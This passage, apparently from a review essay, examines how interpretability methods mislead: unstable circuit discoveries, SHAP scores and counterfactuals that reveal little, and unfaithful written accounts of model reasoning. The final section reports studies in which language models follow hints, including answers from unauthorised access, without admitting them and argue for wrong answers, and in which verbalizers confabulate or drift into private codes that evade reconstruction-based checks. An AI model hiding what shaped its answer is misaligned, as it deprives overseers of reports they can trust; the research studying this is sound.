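All these choices affect the final circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that a component's measured effect varies strongly between inputs, and that small changes in data or settings lead to very different circuits. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how this affects the claim an analyst would report.

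Mahale uses two numbers. The flip rate F is the chance that two analyses picked at random give different claims. If N analyses produce several claims, and n_c of them give claim c, then

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1)).

The modal share is the fraction of analyses that give the most common claim. Suppose ten analysts study one system, and five say a behaviour happens in its early layers, three in its late layers and two in the middle. Of the 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs of analysts, 5 × 4 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 28 agree. The flip rate is 1 − 28/90, or about 0.69, and the modal share is 5/10, or 0.5.

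Mahale proposes accepting a claim only if its modal share is at least 1 − α, where α is the tolerance for disagreement. With a tolerance of 0.2, eight of the ten analysts would have to agree. The rule requires a list of the settings that a competent analyst could defend, but nobody has to decide which analyst used the best ones.

The experiment used GPT-2 small and the same name-completion task. It varied seven things:

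- the rule for finding important connections
- the way of switching off the others
- the kind of corrupted prompt
- the measure of success
- the threshold that set the circuit's size
- the wording of the prompts
- the random sample of prompts

Every option came from a published implementation. One of the seven rules for finding connections crashed on the standard task in its own software library, which left 15,840 combinations of settings. In 8,279 of them, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit, and a fixed program turned each circuit into a claim about its size and whether it lay mostly in the early, middle or late layers.

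73.2% of pairs disagreed, a flip rate of 0.732. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of its connections. The most common claim, a large circuit in the early layers, had a modal share of 0.411, about half of what a tolerance of 0.2 requires. The next most common, with 28.5%, was a small circuit in the late layers. A much vaguer claim with only two possible values, meant for a person affected by a decision, still had a flip rate of 0.395 and a modal share of 0.729.

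| Analyses compared | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| All | 0.732 |
| Same measure of success | 0.594 |
| All, with size left out of the claim | 0.573 |
| Same circuit size | 0.275 |
| Same circuit size, with size left out of the claim | 0.271 |
| Random circuits of the same size | 0.423 |

Fixing the measure of success reduced contradictions more than fixing any of the other six settings, and fixing the sample of prompts made almost no difference. Fixing the circuit's size reduced them far more, so two analysts who agreed on a size beforehand would contradict each other much less often. However, size is a result of the analysis, not one of the seven settings. Size also explains much of the disagreement over whether the circuit is in early or late layers. In Mahale's counts, 84% of the circuits in the largest size class were mainly in early layers, while 74% of those in the smallest class were mainly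 in late ones.

They would still disagree often about small circuits, the ones people can hope to understand. The figure of 0.275 includes 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections, and at each of those two sizes every circuit gave the same claim. For sizes up to 2,000 connections, the flip rate ranged from 0.34 to 0.58. If a claim has a modal share of 0.8, at least 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs agree, so the flip rate can't be above about 0.36. The flip rate was higher than that at seven of the eight sizes up to 2,000, so those seven would fail at a tolerance of 0.2.

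The comparison with random circuits can mislead in a similar way. With all sizes pooled, random circuits looked more stable than the discovered ones, with a flip rate of 0.677, because a random circuit of 1,000 or more connections touches every component of the model and so always leads to the same claim. At equal sizes the discovered circuits were more stable, so they do carry information. The acceptance rule still has a weakness, because large random circuits have a modal share of 1 and would pass it easily. An analyst needs a comparison with random circuits to find out whether a claim is stable only because no result could have changed it.

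The 73.2% figure depends on the mixture of analyses. The threshold rejected 78% of circuits under one measure of success and 0.3% under another, so the second measure supplied 52% of the results instead of the planned 25%. The study also covers only one small model and one task. Mahale has registered a plan to repeat it on Pythia-160m, a model from a different family, but has not yet done so. Mahale doesn't predict whether the flip rate would rise or fall in a larger model, which has more places where a circuit could be.

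### Whether the circuits are really different

Different explanations may describe the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives good evidence that this happens. The researchers had five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, copy a word from earlier in a sequence, and extracted 75 circuits using words of different frequencies. Circuits for rare words were larger and looked specialised, but circuits found with one group of words generally worked on the others too. In the four larger models, the connections common to most word groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests did detect a difference in small networks trained to follow two rules that used different components.

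Mahale replies that the GPT-2 circuits are not interchangeable. Two of them were either both right or both wrong on 60% of examples, but chance would produce nearly as much agreement. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015.

Mahale's result does not refute the finding that circuits that work are often interchangeable. Accuracy ranged from 51% to 95% depending on the circuit's size, and guessing between two names would score about 50%. Two circuits that are both close to guessing will be right on different examples whatever their mechanisms are. The most accurate circuits agreed on about 92% of examples, and a low kappa there mainly means that their few errors were on different examples.

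Even if the circuits are interchangeable, "early layers" and "late layers" are still contradictory answers to the question of where a behaviour happens. Makou and colleagues recommend running the extraction several times and keeping only the connections that most runs select, which would at least give a more stable answer. But that stability may come partly from using the same search method each time. When Chen and colleagues penalised overlap between circuits and collected 20 of them for one task, the set of connections common to all of them kept shrinking.

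A coarser description might also hide the differences, but it may then fail to distinguish one task from another. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits made of whole components with circuits made of single neurons in five models. The component circuits were consistent across examples of a task, but they were much the same for unrelated tasks. The neuron circuits were specific to a task but varied from one example to the next.

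When theories fit equally well, scientists often choose the simpler one. In the tiny network, this rules out the circuit with both nodes, even though it is the only one that passes the extra tests. The circuits with only A and only B remain tied, and no general preference for simplicity can break the tie because swapping the nodes leaves the network unchanged. Méloux and colleagues also found that sparsity did not single out one explanation in their trained networks, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. Simplicity is still useful for ruling out needlessly complicated explanations, if the researcher reports it as an assumption.

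### Two contradictory papers and a third

A realist would say that the network runs a particular algorithm and that better research will find it. The best test of this view so far involves networks that learned to combine permutations. Such a network receives two reorderings of, say, five items and must output the result of applying one after the other. Five items have 120 reorderings, so there are 14,400 possible inputs, few enough to check them all.

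Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the networks use representation theory, a branch of mathematics that turns each reordering into a matrix. On their account, each network multiplies the matrices for its two inputs and finds the reordering that matches the product. They supported this by analysing the weights and switching off parts of the networks.

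Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the set-up and found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in a trivial case where the matrices are single numbers. They found neurons that sort reorderings into classes, such as all those that put item 5 in first place. A typical neuron is inactive if the result belongs to its class, and many such neurons together identify the answer. They argued that most of the earlier evidence fitted this account equally well. They also tested the account by altering the network. For instance, when they replaced the function that sets a neuron's negative values to zero with one that makes them positive, the network's error fell, as the account predicts.

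*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) showed that both earlier papers described real properties of individual neurons but did not explain how the neurons combine. In its account, the matrices shuffle a small fixed set of vectors, and the network computes its answer by comparing pairs of them. A neuron that reads these vectors shows both the matrix pattern and the sorting into classes.

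They tested the accounts by turning them into proofs. A correct explanation should let a program guarantee the network's accuracy faster than by checking every input. For 45 of 100 networks trained on five items, the new account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy in about a third of the time needed to check every input. For about half, it guaranteed nothing, and many of those networks turned out to deviate from the account. The sorting account guaranteed nothing for any network, though this does not refute it, because a clumsy proof can fail even when the explanation is correct. But Wu and colleagues also took a network that the sorting account could not describe and repeated the interventions that had been used to support that account. The results went in the same direction, so those interventions would have seemed to confirm the account even where it was false.

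Lan and colleagues use this case to argue for audits of interpretability research, because the first two papers had both passed peer review. The case also gives realists some support, since further work produced a better account than either paper had. But that work took 20 months and left about half of the networks unexplained, even though they had only one hidden layer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that realists need identifiability more than anyone, because the existence of a true algorithm doesn't help a researcher whose evidence fits other algorithms equally well.

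Other researchers accept several explanations if each one lets them predict and control the model. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute in which critics showed that a patching method could activate normally inactive pathways. The method's defenders replied, in part, that the resulting explanation still met those practical goals. This defence is reasonable when the goal is clear beforehand. In the tiny network, the circuit with A alone correctly predicts every ordinary output, but a developer who removed A would not stop the behaviour, because B would still produce it.

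## Feature scores and counterfactuals that say little about the model

Specialists do most of the research on circuits, but a doctor or a loan applicant is more likely to receive feature scores or a counterfactual explanation, which are easier to produce and read. A provider can sometimes compute these explanations exactly, but even then they may reveal almost nothing about what the model would do with a different input, which is usually what the reader wants to know.

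### How SHAP computes a score

SHAP uses a formula that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the winnings of a game among its players. Here the players are the features and the winnings are the prediction. Let S be a set of features whose values are known. The value function v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S keep their actual values and the others take values from a background dataset. With d features in total, the score of feature j is

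Φ_j = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with j added) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain j, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is a weight. If the features become known one at a time in random order, it is the chance that exactly the features in S come before j. The score is therefore the average change in v at the moment j's value becomes known. The scores always add up to the prediction minus the model's average output.

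Take the model f = x1 × x2, where each feature is independently +1 or −1 with equal chance, and explain its output of 1 at the point (1, 1). With no features known, the average output is 0. It is still 0 when only x1 is known, because x2 is as likely to be −1 as +1, and the same holds when only x2 is known. With both known it is 1. Both weights are ½, so

Φ_1 = ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0) = ½,

and Φ_2 is also ½.

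A reader who sees two positive scores will probably infer that both features push the output up, so that reversing both would bring it down. But (−1) × (−1) is also 1, and the output doesn't change. Reversing only one feature lowers the output by 2, which is four times that feature's score. Now compare f with the model g = (x1 + x2)/2:

| | f = x1 × x2 | g = (x1 + x2)/2 |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP scores at (1, 1) | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
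| Output at (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Output with x1 reversed | −1 | 0 |
| Output with both reversed | 1 | −1 |

The inference is right for g and wrong for f, and the scores give no clue as to which model produced them.

A score of zero can mislead too. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a model with two binary features. Its output is always 1 when x1 = 1. When x1 = 0, the output is 1.5 if x2 = 1 and −0.5 if x2 = 0. At (1, 1), x1 alone guarantees the output, but SHAP gives it a score of 0 and gives x2 a score of 0.25. Learning x1 raises the average output by 0.25 if x2 is unknown and lowers it by 0.25 if x2 is known, so the two effects cancel. Létoffé and colleagues blame the value function and want to replace it with one based on which features are enough to guarantee the prediction. One could also defend the 0 as a correct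 measure of x1's average effect, but few readers will be looking for that.

### The choice of baseline

The ½ in the first example is itself an average of quite different answers. Suppose SHAP fills in the unknown features from a single fixed input, the baseline, instead of a dataset. There are four possible baselines:

| Baseline | Score of x1 at (1, 1) | Score of x2 at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
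| (1, −1) | 0 | 2 |
| (−1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| (−1, −1) | 0 | 0 |

Each row is easy to understand by itself. For instance, only x2 differs between (1, −1) and (1, 1), so x2 gets credit for the whole rise from −1 to 1. Each column averages ½, although no row contains a ½.

A real background dataset has the same effect on a larger scale. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) notes that changing the dataset changes the quantity SHAP approximates. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compared eight variants of SHAP that differ in how they fill in absent features. The variant with a baseline of zeros did best on one standard faithfulness test, but its rankings did not match those of the variants that sample from real data. They also had 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, complete 3,735 case reviews with these explanations. No variant improved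 the reviewers' performance, but the explanations made them more confident.

### Inputs that could not exist

Filling in features from a dataset while ignoring the known ones also produces impossible inputs. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) give the examples of retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. The model has never seen such cases, so its outputs on them can be more or less arbitrary, but they still count towards the average. Researchers have known about this problem since at least 2019, when *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* appeared. Yet according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used Shapley method for tree models, still fill in features this way by default, which inflates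 the apparent importance of correlated features.

The alternative, conditional SHAP, draws the absent features only from values that fit the known ones. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two versions agree only when the features are independent. For an extreme case of dependence, suppose x1 and x2 are always equal, and the only real inputs are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), which are equally common. The three models below give the same outputs as one another on both inputs.

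| Model | Default SHAP at (1, 1) | Conditional SHAP at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 and 0 | ½ and ½ |
| x2 | 0 and 1 | ½ and ½ |
| 2·x1 − x2 | 2 and −1 | ½ and ½ |

Default SHAP distinguishes the models, but only by their outputs on inputs that never occur. Conditional SHAP gives them the same scores because they behave identically in practice, and it gives x2 half the credit even in the first model, which ignores x2. Finding out what a model's formula contains requires the default version, but someone studying what its predictions reveal about real people may prefer the conditional one. The conditional version is much harder to compute because it requires estimating how every group of features depends on every other.

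Correlation also makes faithful rankings unstable, because a retrained model can use x2 instead of x1 and still make the same predictions. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that when features are collinear, no ranking can be faithful, stable under retraining and complete (meaning it orders every pair of features) all at once. A developer can avoid this problem by ranking correlated features as tied.

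To avoid impossible inputs when measuring a feature's importance across a whole dataset, Borgonovo and colleagues put the data on a normal scale, predict the feature from the others, and shuffle only the part that the prediction misses. The normal scale keeps the shuffled values within the range of the real ones. If the dependence between features is a Gaussian copula, the shuffled data follow the same distribution as the original. But this method measures only the information that a feature adds to the others. If x1 and x2 are always equal, each predicts the other perfectly, so nothing is left to shuffle and both get an importance of zero.

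### No better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the problem in these examples is general. Their theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the prediction minus the average output over the baseline. It is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each score depends only on its own feature's function. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the input.

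The theorem makes two assumptions. The feature must be able to vary continuously around its current value, and some baseline values must lie outside the range the user is asking about. The class of possible models must also be rich enough that, for any model, another behaves the same inside that range but differently outside it. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Under these assumptions, no rule based only on the scores can beat random guessing in the worst case at determining whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases. If a rule returns "rising" with probability at least p for every model whose output rises, it also returns "rising" with probability at least p, or arbitrarily close to p, for some model whose output falls.

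A model with one feature shows why. Completeness requires the feature's score to equal f(x) minus the model's average output over the baseline, so the score does not depend on the model's slope at x. A rising model and a falling model can have the same output at x, and changing either one far from x can make their average outputs equal too, which gives the feature the same score in both.

A feature score can have the wrong sign even when the model isn't contrived. Take f(x) = ax² − x at x = 1, with a baseline that is +0.87 or −0.87 with equal chance. The slope at x = 1 is 2a − 1, while the score is about 0.25a − 1. If a = 1, the output is rising but the score is −0.75. The sign is wrong for any a between 0.5 and about 4, which is about 31% of cases if a follows a standard normal distribution. Bilodeau and colleagues derive an error rate of between a quarter and a half for a family of such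 models. But the rate depends heavily on the baseline. If the baseline is always 0.9, the sign is wrong less than 1% of the time, because the score then measures the change in output over the short step from 0.9 to 1.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so scores might still be useful for the models people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images. They used the scores to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. They found the true answers by running each network on copies of the input with the feature moved by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets,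 but no method clearly beat guessing on images. Integrated Gradients generally did worse with a baseline of zeros than with each feature's lowest value, which a user couldn't have known beforehand.

People do make the inferences that the theorem rules out. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials whose researchers concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on the survival measure. That may have been true, but the values alone couldn't establish it.

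### What makes an explanation informative

The theorem does not cover counterfactual explanations, which have no scores to add up. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) develops a test that applies to both feature scores and counterfactuals. It represents what the recipient already knows as a class F of functions that the model could be. After seeing the prediction for an input x0, the recipient can rule out every function in F that gives a different output for x0. After seeing the explanation, the recipient can also rule out every remaining function that would have been explained differently.

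An explanation is *informative* if it also narrows down what the model might predict on other inputs. More exactly, if we draw n inputs at random from the data, there must be a positive chance that the explanation rules out some pattern of outputs on them that was possible given the prediction alone.

If the recipient knows that the model is linear, for example, the prediction and the gradient together determine the whole function, so the gradient is highly informative. But if the function may also have wiggles too small to matter to any prediction, the gradient at x0 could come entirely from a wiggle, so it becomes uninformative.

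Günther and colleagues proved similar results for four kinds of explanation of models that use tabular data. One kind is the anchor, a rule such as "income below $40,000 and age below 30", given with its precision, which is the share of matching cases that receive the same decision.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the recipient knows only that the model is | Informative if the recipient also knows |
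|---|---|---|
| Gradient | differentiable, even with limited steepness | a limit on how fast the slope changes |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | a limit on the depth |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | a decision tree of any depth | a limit on the depth |
| Counterfactual from an ordinary search | a decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | a limit on the depth, or a limit on steepness plus the model's score at the counterfactual |

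SHAP belongs in the table even though its scores average over inputs from across the dataset. Every such average, apart from the overall mean, uses only inputs that share at least one exact feature value with x0, so a deep tree can place a tiny leaf around each of the n sampled inputs and give it any output without changing the averages. More explanations don't help, since a deep enough tree can satisfy any finite number of them and still give any outputs on the sample.

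The standard is strict because it counts only what the recipient can conclude with certainty. A developer who has seen thousands of explanations might reasonably think some functions very unlikely, but Günther and colleagues leave such probabilistic conclusions to future work. They also accept that uninformative explanations can be useful as rough guides, for instance when debugging code. The standard is lenient in that an explanation only has to rule out something, however little. Their proof for trees of limited depth K needs about 2^K sampled inputs to find a difference, which is about a million for a depth of 20.

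An explanation can also be informative when the model is complex. An anchor with 100% precision guarantees the decision throughout a region, however deep the tree. If a counterfactual is provably the closest one, every closer input must receive the original decision. Practical search programs don't guarantee that the counterfactual they find is the closest.

*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) proposes a consistency test, which requires inputs with the same explanation to have the same prediction. SHAP passes perfectly because its scores and a constant add up to the prediction. But an "explanation" that merely repeated the prediction would also pass. Dasgupta and colleagues also have a test of whether the reason given for one case holds for others, but they don't apply it to SHAP because the scores come with no statement of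 which other cases they cover.

### The loan applicant's three assumptions

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) shows how this affects someone who tries to act on an explanation. A bank denies a loan to a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account. The bank tells her she would have received it with a balance of $14,000. She plans to increase her income to $55,000, save $5,000 a year, and apply again at 34.

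The counterfactual is a fact about one point: a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and a balance of $14,000 gets the loan. Her plan needs more than that, and she will probably make three assumptions:

- *Monotonicity*: going further in the recommended direction does no harm, so a balance of $20,000 would also be enough.
- *Stability of the counterfactual*: the advice still works if her other features change a little, such as her age. Formally, there is a box around the counterfactual in which the model approves everyone.
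- *Stability around the input*: similar people are also denied now and would be approved after the same change. Formally, there is a box around her present position in which this holds for everyone.

A random forest, which lets many decision trees vote, can break all of them. The following miniature forest has three trees and approves a loan if at least two vote for it. Tree A votes yes if the balance is at least $12,000. Tree B votes yes if the applicant is under 33, earns at least $48,000 and has a balance below $18,000. Tree C votes yes if income is at least $60,000. (Tree B's upper limit makes little sense, but trees can pick up such patterns from a few unusual cases in the training data.)

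| Age, income, balance | A | B | C | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32, $50,000, $4,000 (the applicant now) | no | yes | no | denied |
| 32, $50,000, $14,000 (the counterfactual) | yes | yes | no | approved |
| 32, $50,000, $20,000 (she saves more) | yes | no | no | denied |
| 34, $55,000, $14,000 (her actual plan) | yes | no | no | denied |
| 31, $46,000, $14,000 (a similar applicant who follows the advice) | yes | no | no | denied |

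The bank's statement was true, but the applicant who followed it would still be denied. Günther and colleagues found similar behaviour in a forest of 20 trees trained on Californian census data to predict who had a high income. One counterfactual recommendation was to work more hours, but increasing the hours further changed the prediction back.

They also proved that a counterfactual with neither kind of stability is uninformative if the recipient knows only that the model is continuous, but one with a stated box of either kind is informative. Monotonicity alone is not enough, because it covers only people who match the counterfactual exactly in every other feature.

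The miniature forest does have a box around its counterfactual, because it approves anyone under 33 who earns at least $48,000 and has between $12,000 and $18,000. The counterfactual therefore meets the formal definition of stability, but the applicant's plan fails because she will be 34. She needs to know the size of the box. The closest possible counterfactual would not help her either, because it guarantees only that every smaller change would fail, not that a larger one would succeed.

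### Simple models and verified regions

Defenders of these methods can reply that many real models are much better behaved than the worst cases the theorems allow. This is true of some models, such as linear ones, whose behaviour is recovered exactly by all the attribution methods that Bilodeau and colleagues tested. The plain gradient is also reliable on any differentiable model for very small changes in a feature.

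SHAP also works well on additive models, which are sums of one function per feature. Each score is the height of that feature's curve, measured from its average. A developer can make a model additive by building it from trees that split only once, so that each tree uses a single feature. One score gives only one point on a curve, so the reader needs to see scores for many cases.

A plot of many scores can also mislead when a model is not additive, and most models are not. Günther and colleagues describe a doctor using a model to predict heart disease. A 43-year-old patient has an age score of −0.22, while patients aged 53 have age scores near zero. The doctor may conclude that the model would predict a higher risk if the patient were older. But among 50 similar cases for one patient, the age scores rose with age while the model's prediction for that patient fell. A plot of age scores doesn't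 show that changing a patient's age also changes the scores of other features, such as chest pain during exercise.

The provider can check for this by taking the patient's 50 nearest neighbours, varying each one's age within the group's age range, and recording how the predictions change. It then draws the highest and lowest of these changes around the plot. If the band between them is narrow, the plot describes the model's behaviour in that region, but if it is wide, the doctor should not read the plot as a prediction about age.

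A second check measures the variance of each feature's scores among similar patients with the same value of that feature. If this variance is at most ε for each of the d features, an additive model can approximate the real model in that region with a mean squared error of at most d²ε. With ten features and an ε of 0.0001, the error is at most 0.01.

Stable scores also limit how much the prediction can change, because the prediction is the sum of the scores and a constant. Suppose a model with ten features gives a patient a probability of 0.7, and the provider has verified that no score changes by more than 0.02 within some region around that patient. Then every prediction in that region lies between 0.5 and 0.9. A single set of scores can't give such a guarantee about other patients.

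Counterfactuals are easier to check if the model is a single decision tree. Each split on the path to the counterfactual's leaf sets an upper or lower limit on a feature, and these limits form the box in which the advice holds. To find which similar applicants can use the same advice, the provider shifts this box back by the recommended change and keeps the part that overlaps with the applicant's own leaf.

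For a forest, the provider can take the overlap of the boxes from all the trees. In the miniature forest, the overlap covers people under 33 with an income between $48,000 and $60,000 and a balance between $12,000 and $18,000. The true region is larger, since the forest also approves people in these age and balance ranges who earn more than $60,000. With hundreds of trees, the overlap can become too small to be useful, even where the forest works well.

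These checks need access to the model, which the applicant and the doctor don't have. Either the provider reports the result with the explanation, as on an explanation card, or an outsider has to query the model, which took roughly 20,000 evaluations in one example by Bilodeau and colleagues. The result also holds only for the model the provider checked, so if the bank retrains its model before the applicant turns 34, the old box no longer applies to her.

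## Written accounts of a model's thinking that are fluent and false

The loan applicant went wrong by filling in what the bank's explanation left out. Written accounts of a model's thinking leave less to fill in, but they can be false. A language model can write out its reasons for an answer, and a verbalizer can describe another model's activations in ordinary sentences. Developers train reasoning models mainly to reach right answers, and a false sentence can help with that. They train the newest verbalizers to write text from which another network can rebuild the activation, and a false sentence can help with that too.

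### Hints that models follow without mentioning

Stated reasoning is hard to check because nobody can observe a model's real reasons. In 2025, Anthropic researchers got around this by supplying a possible reason themselves. They asked a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A or a fake answer key in the question's metadata. If the model switched to the hinted option, the hint had probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought would mention the hint.

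On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 did so in 39%. For more worrying hints, such as an answer obtained through unauthorised access to a system, Claude mentioned the hint 41% of the time and R1 19%. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer on average than the faithful ones, so the models weren't leaving the hint out to save space.

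Anthropic then trained Claude on difficult mathematics and coding problems, hoping that a model that relied more on its written reasoning would also report it more faithfully. Faithfulness rose at first but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to choose these answers more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test settings they mentioned the hint in less than 2% of cases. They often argued for the wrong answer instead.

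A chain of thought that doesn't mention a hint is poor evidence that no hint affected the answer, though one that does mention a hint is decent evidence that the model took it into account. Anthropic points out that its questions were easy enough to answer without written reasoning. On harder tasks, a model may have to write down the steps it depends on, so the rates Anthropic measured may not carry over.

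### Newer models and different judges

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 questions with six kinds of hint. One kind only reordered the options. The other five changed the answer in 10,276 cases, about a third of the runs. The chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was almost unrelated to model size.

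R1 itself scored 74.8% in this test, so these numbers may not show as great an improvement on 2025 as they seem to. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit than Anthropic's, that DeepSeek may have updated the model, and that the judge applied a broader standard. The judge's standard matters a great deal, as a second way of scoring the same answers shows. This method used a search for telltale phrases, then had three other language models assess the cases where the search found none.

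| Hint | Acknowledged, by Claude's judgement | Acknowledged, by phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer key in the metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Answer from unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The phrase search counted any mention of the hint, while Claude had to decide whether the reasoning *depended* on it. A model might note the professor's opinion, promise to work the problem out independently, and then argue for the professor's answer. It would have mentioned the hint without admitting that the hint affected its answer. Anyone who reports a faithfulness rate therefore has to say whether they counted mentions or dependence.

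When researchers reran Anthropic's test on thirty models in 2026, every model, including recent ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, still followed some wrong hints. All thirty mentioned a hint more often when it was wrong than when it was right. The rerun also showed that part of the disagreement about R1 comes from the choice of judge. An older Claude model put R1's rate close to Anthropic's 39%, but a newer Claude model rated the same transcripts much higher, and nobody has established which judge is right. Developers of the newest commercial models release only a summary of the chain of thought, so if the hint is missing, a tester can't tell whether the model or the summary left it out.

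Some apparent unfaithfulness may also be due to chance. Young asked each question only once without a hint. A model whose answer varies between two options from run to run might give the hinted one for unrelated reasons, and would then be counted as unfaithful for not mentioning the hint.

By a rough keyword count, Young found that the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their thinking texts but in only 28.6% of the answers they gave the user. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B did so in 93% of its thinking texts and none of its answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a companion study, found that in 55.4% of cases the acknowledgement appeared only in the thinking text. Young takes the gap to mean that models suppress what they have recognised. That may be too strong, because the prompts asked the models to select exactly one answer, and a model that replies with only a letter gives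 no reasons and so doesn't mention the hint either. Whatever the cause, a user who sees only the final answer misses most of this evidence.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

A verbalizer could in principle reveal what a model's own account omits, because it works from the model's activations. The most prominent design is the natural language autoencoder of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. It consists of a fixed target, a verbalizer and a reconstructor, all made from the same language model.

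1. The target reads a text, and the researchers save its activation h at one word and one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the network. They scale h to length 1.
2. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector. The prompt contains a placeholder, and the researchers put h where the numbers for that placeholder would normally go. The verbalizer then writes a few short paragraphs, z.
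3. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one that produced h, reads z and nothing else. It returns its best guess at the activation, ĥ.
4. Untrained copies produce nonsense, so both networks get a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads many snippets of text and writes what a language model might be thinking about at the end of each. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce activations from the summaries.
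5. Reinforcement learning follows. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation and receives a higher reward for those with a smaller error ‖h − ĥ‖². A penalty keeps its writing close to the style it learned in the warm start. Meanwhile the reconstructor keeps learning from the new descriptions.

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

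where h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor gets this down to 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The warm start alone typically gives 0.3 to 0.4, and the fully trained autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The description affects the reward only through ĥ, the vector that the reconstructor produces from it, so a false claim can raise the reward. Suppose a passage is about a royal dynasty, and the verbalizer names a king the passage never mentions. If the name moves ĥ towards the region for that dynasty, the false claim raises the reward.

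*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no reconstruction score can rule such errors out. Take any autoencoder, and make its verbalizer swap the words "rabbit" and "mouse" in everything it writes and its reconstructor swap them back before reading. The reconstructor then receives the same text as before, so every ĥ and every score stays the same. But a person who reads the descriptions will believe that the model is thinking about mice when it is thinking about rabbits. The warm start makes a swap this blatant unlikely, because both networks begin with ordinary English. In early runs without the warm start, some descriptions became garbled while the FVE went up.

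Milder private codes do arise in training. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, trained small autoencoders on made-up stories and market scenes in which every fact was known. In all five standard runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor came to rely on false wording. When Dingeto brought in a reconstructor that had never seen the verbalizer's output, most of the reliance on false wording disappeared, while the true claims remained useful. The large autoencoders seem less prone to this. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French, the reconstructions became only slightly worse.

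### How much of the text is false

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model split the descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations into separate claims and check each one against the text Opus had been reading. The text supported about 64% of the claims about general themes, 28% of those that named a particular person or thing, and 24% of those about details such as quotations. Most of the false claims were related to the text, but some were invented. In one example from Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a description attributed the words "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that did not contain them.

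*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* reports results for four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. One judge saw only an autoencoder's description and either answered questions about the source text's topic, grammar and other properties or picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates. A second judge compared every claim in the description with the source text.

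| Target model | Questions about the text answered correctly | True continuation picked | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of the description they take up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% | 67.5% |
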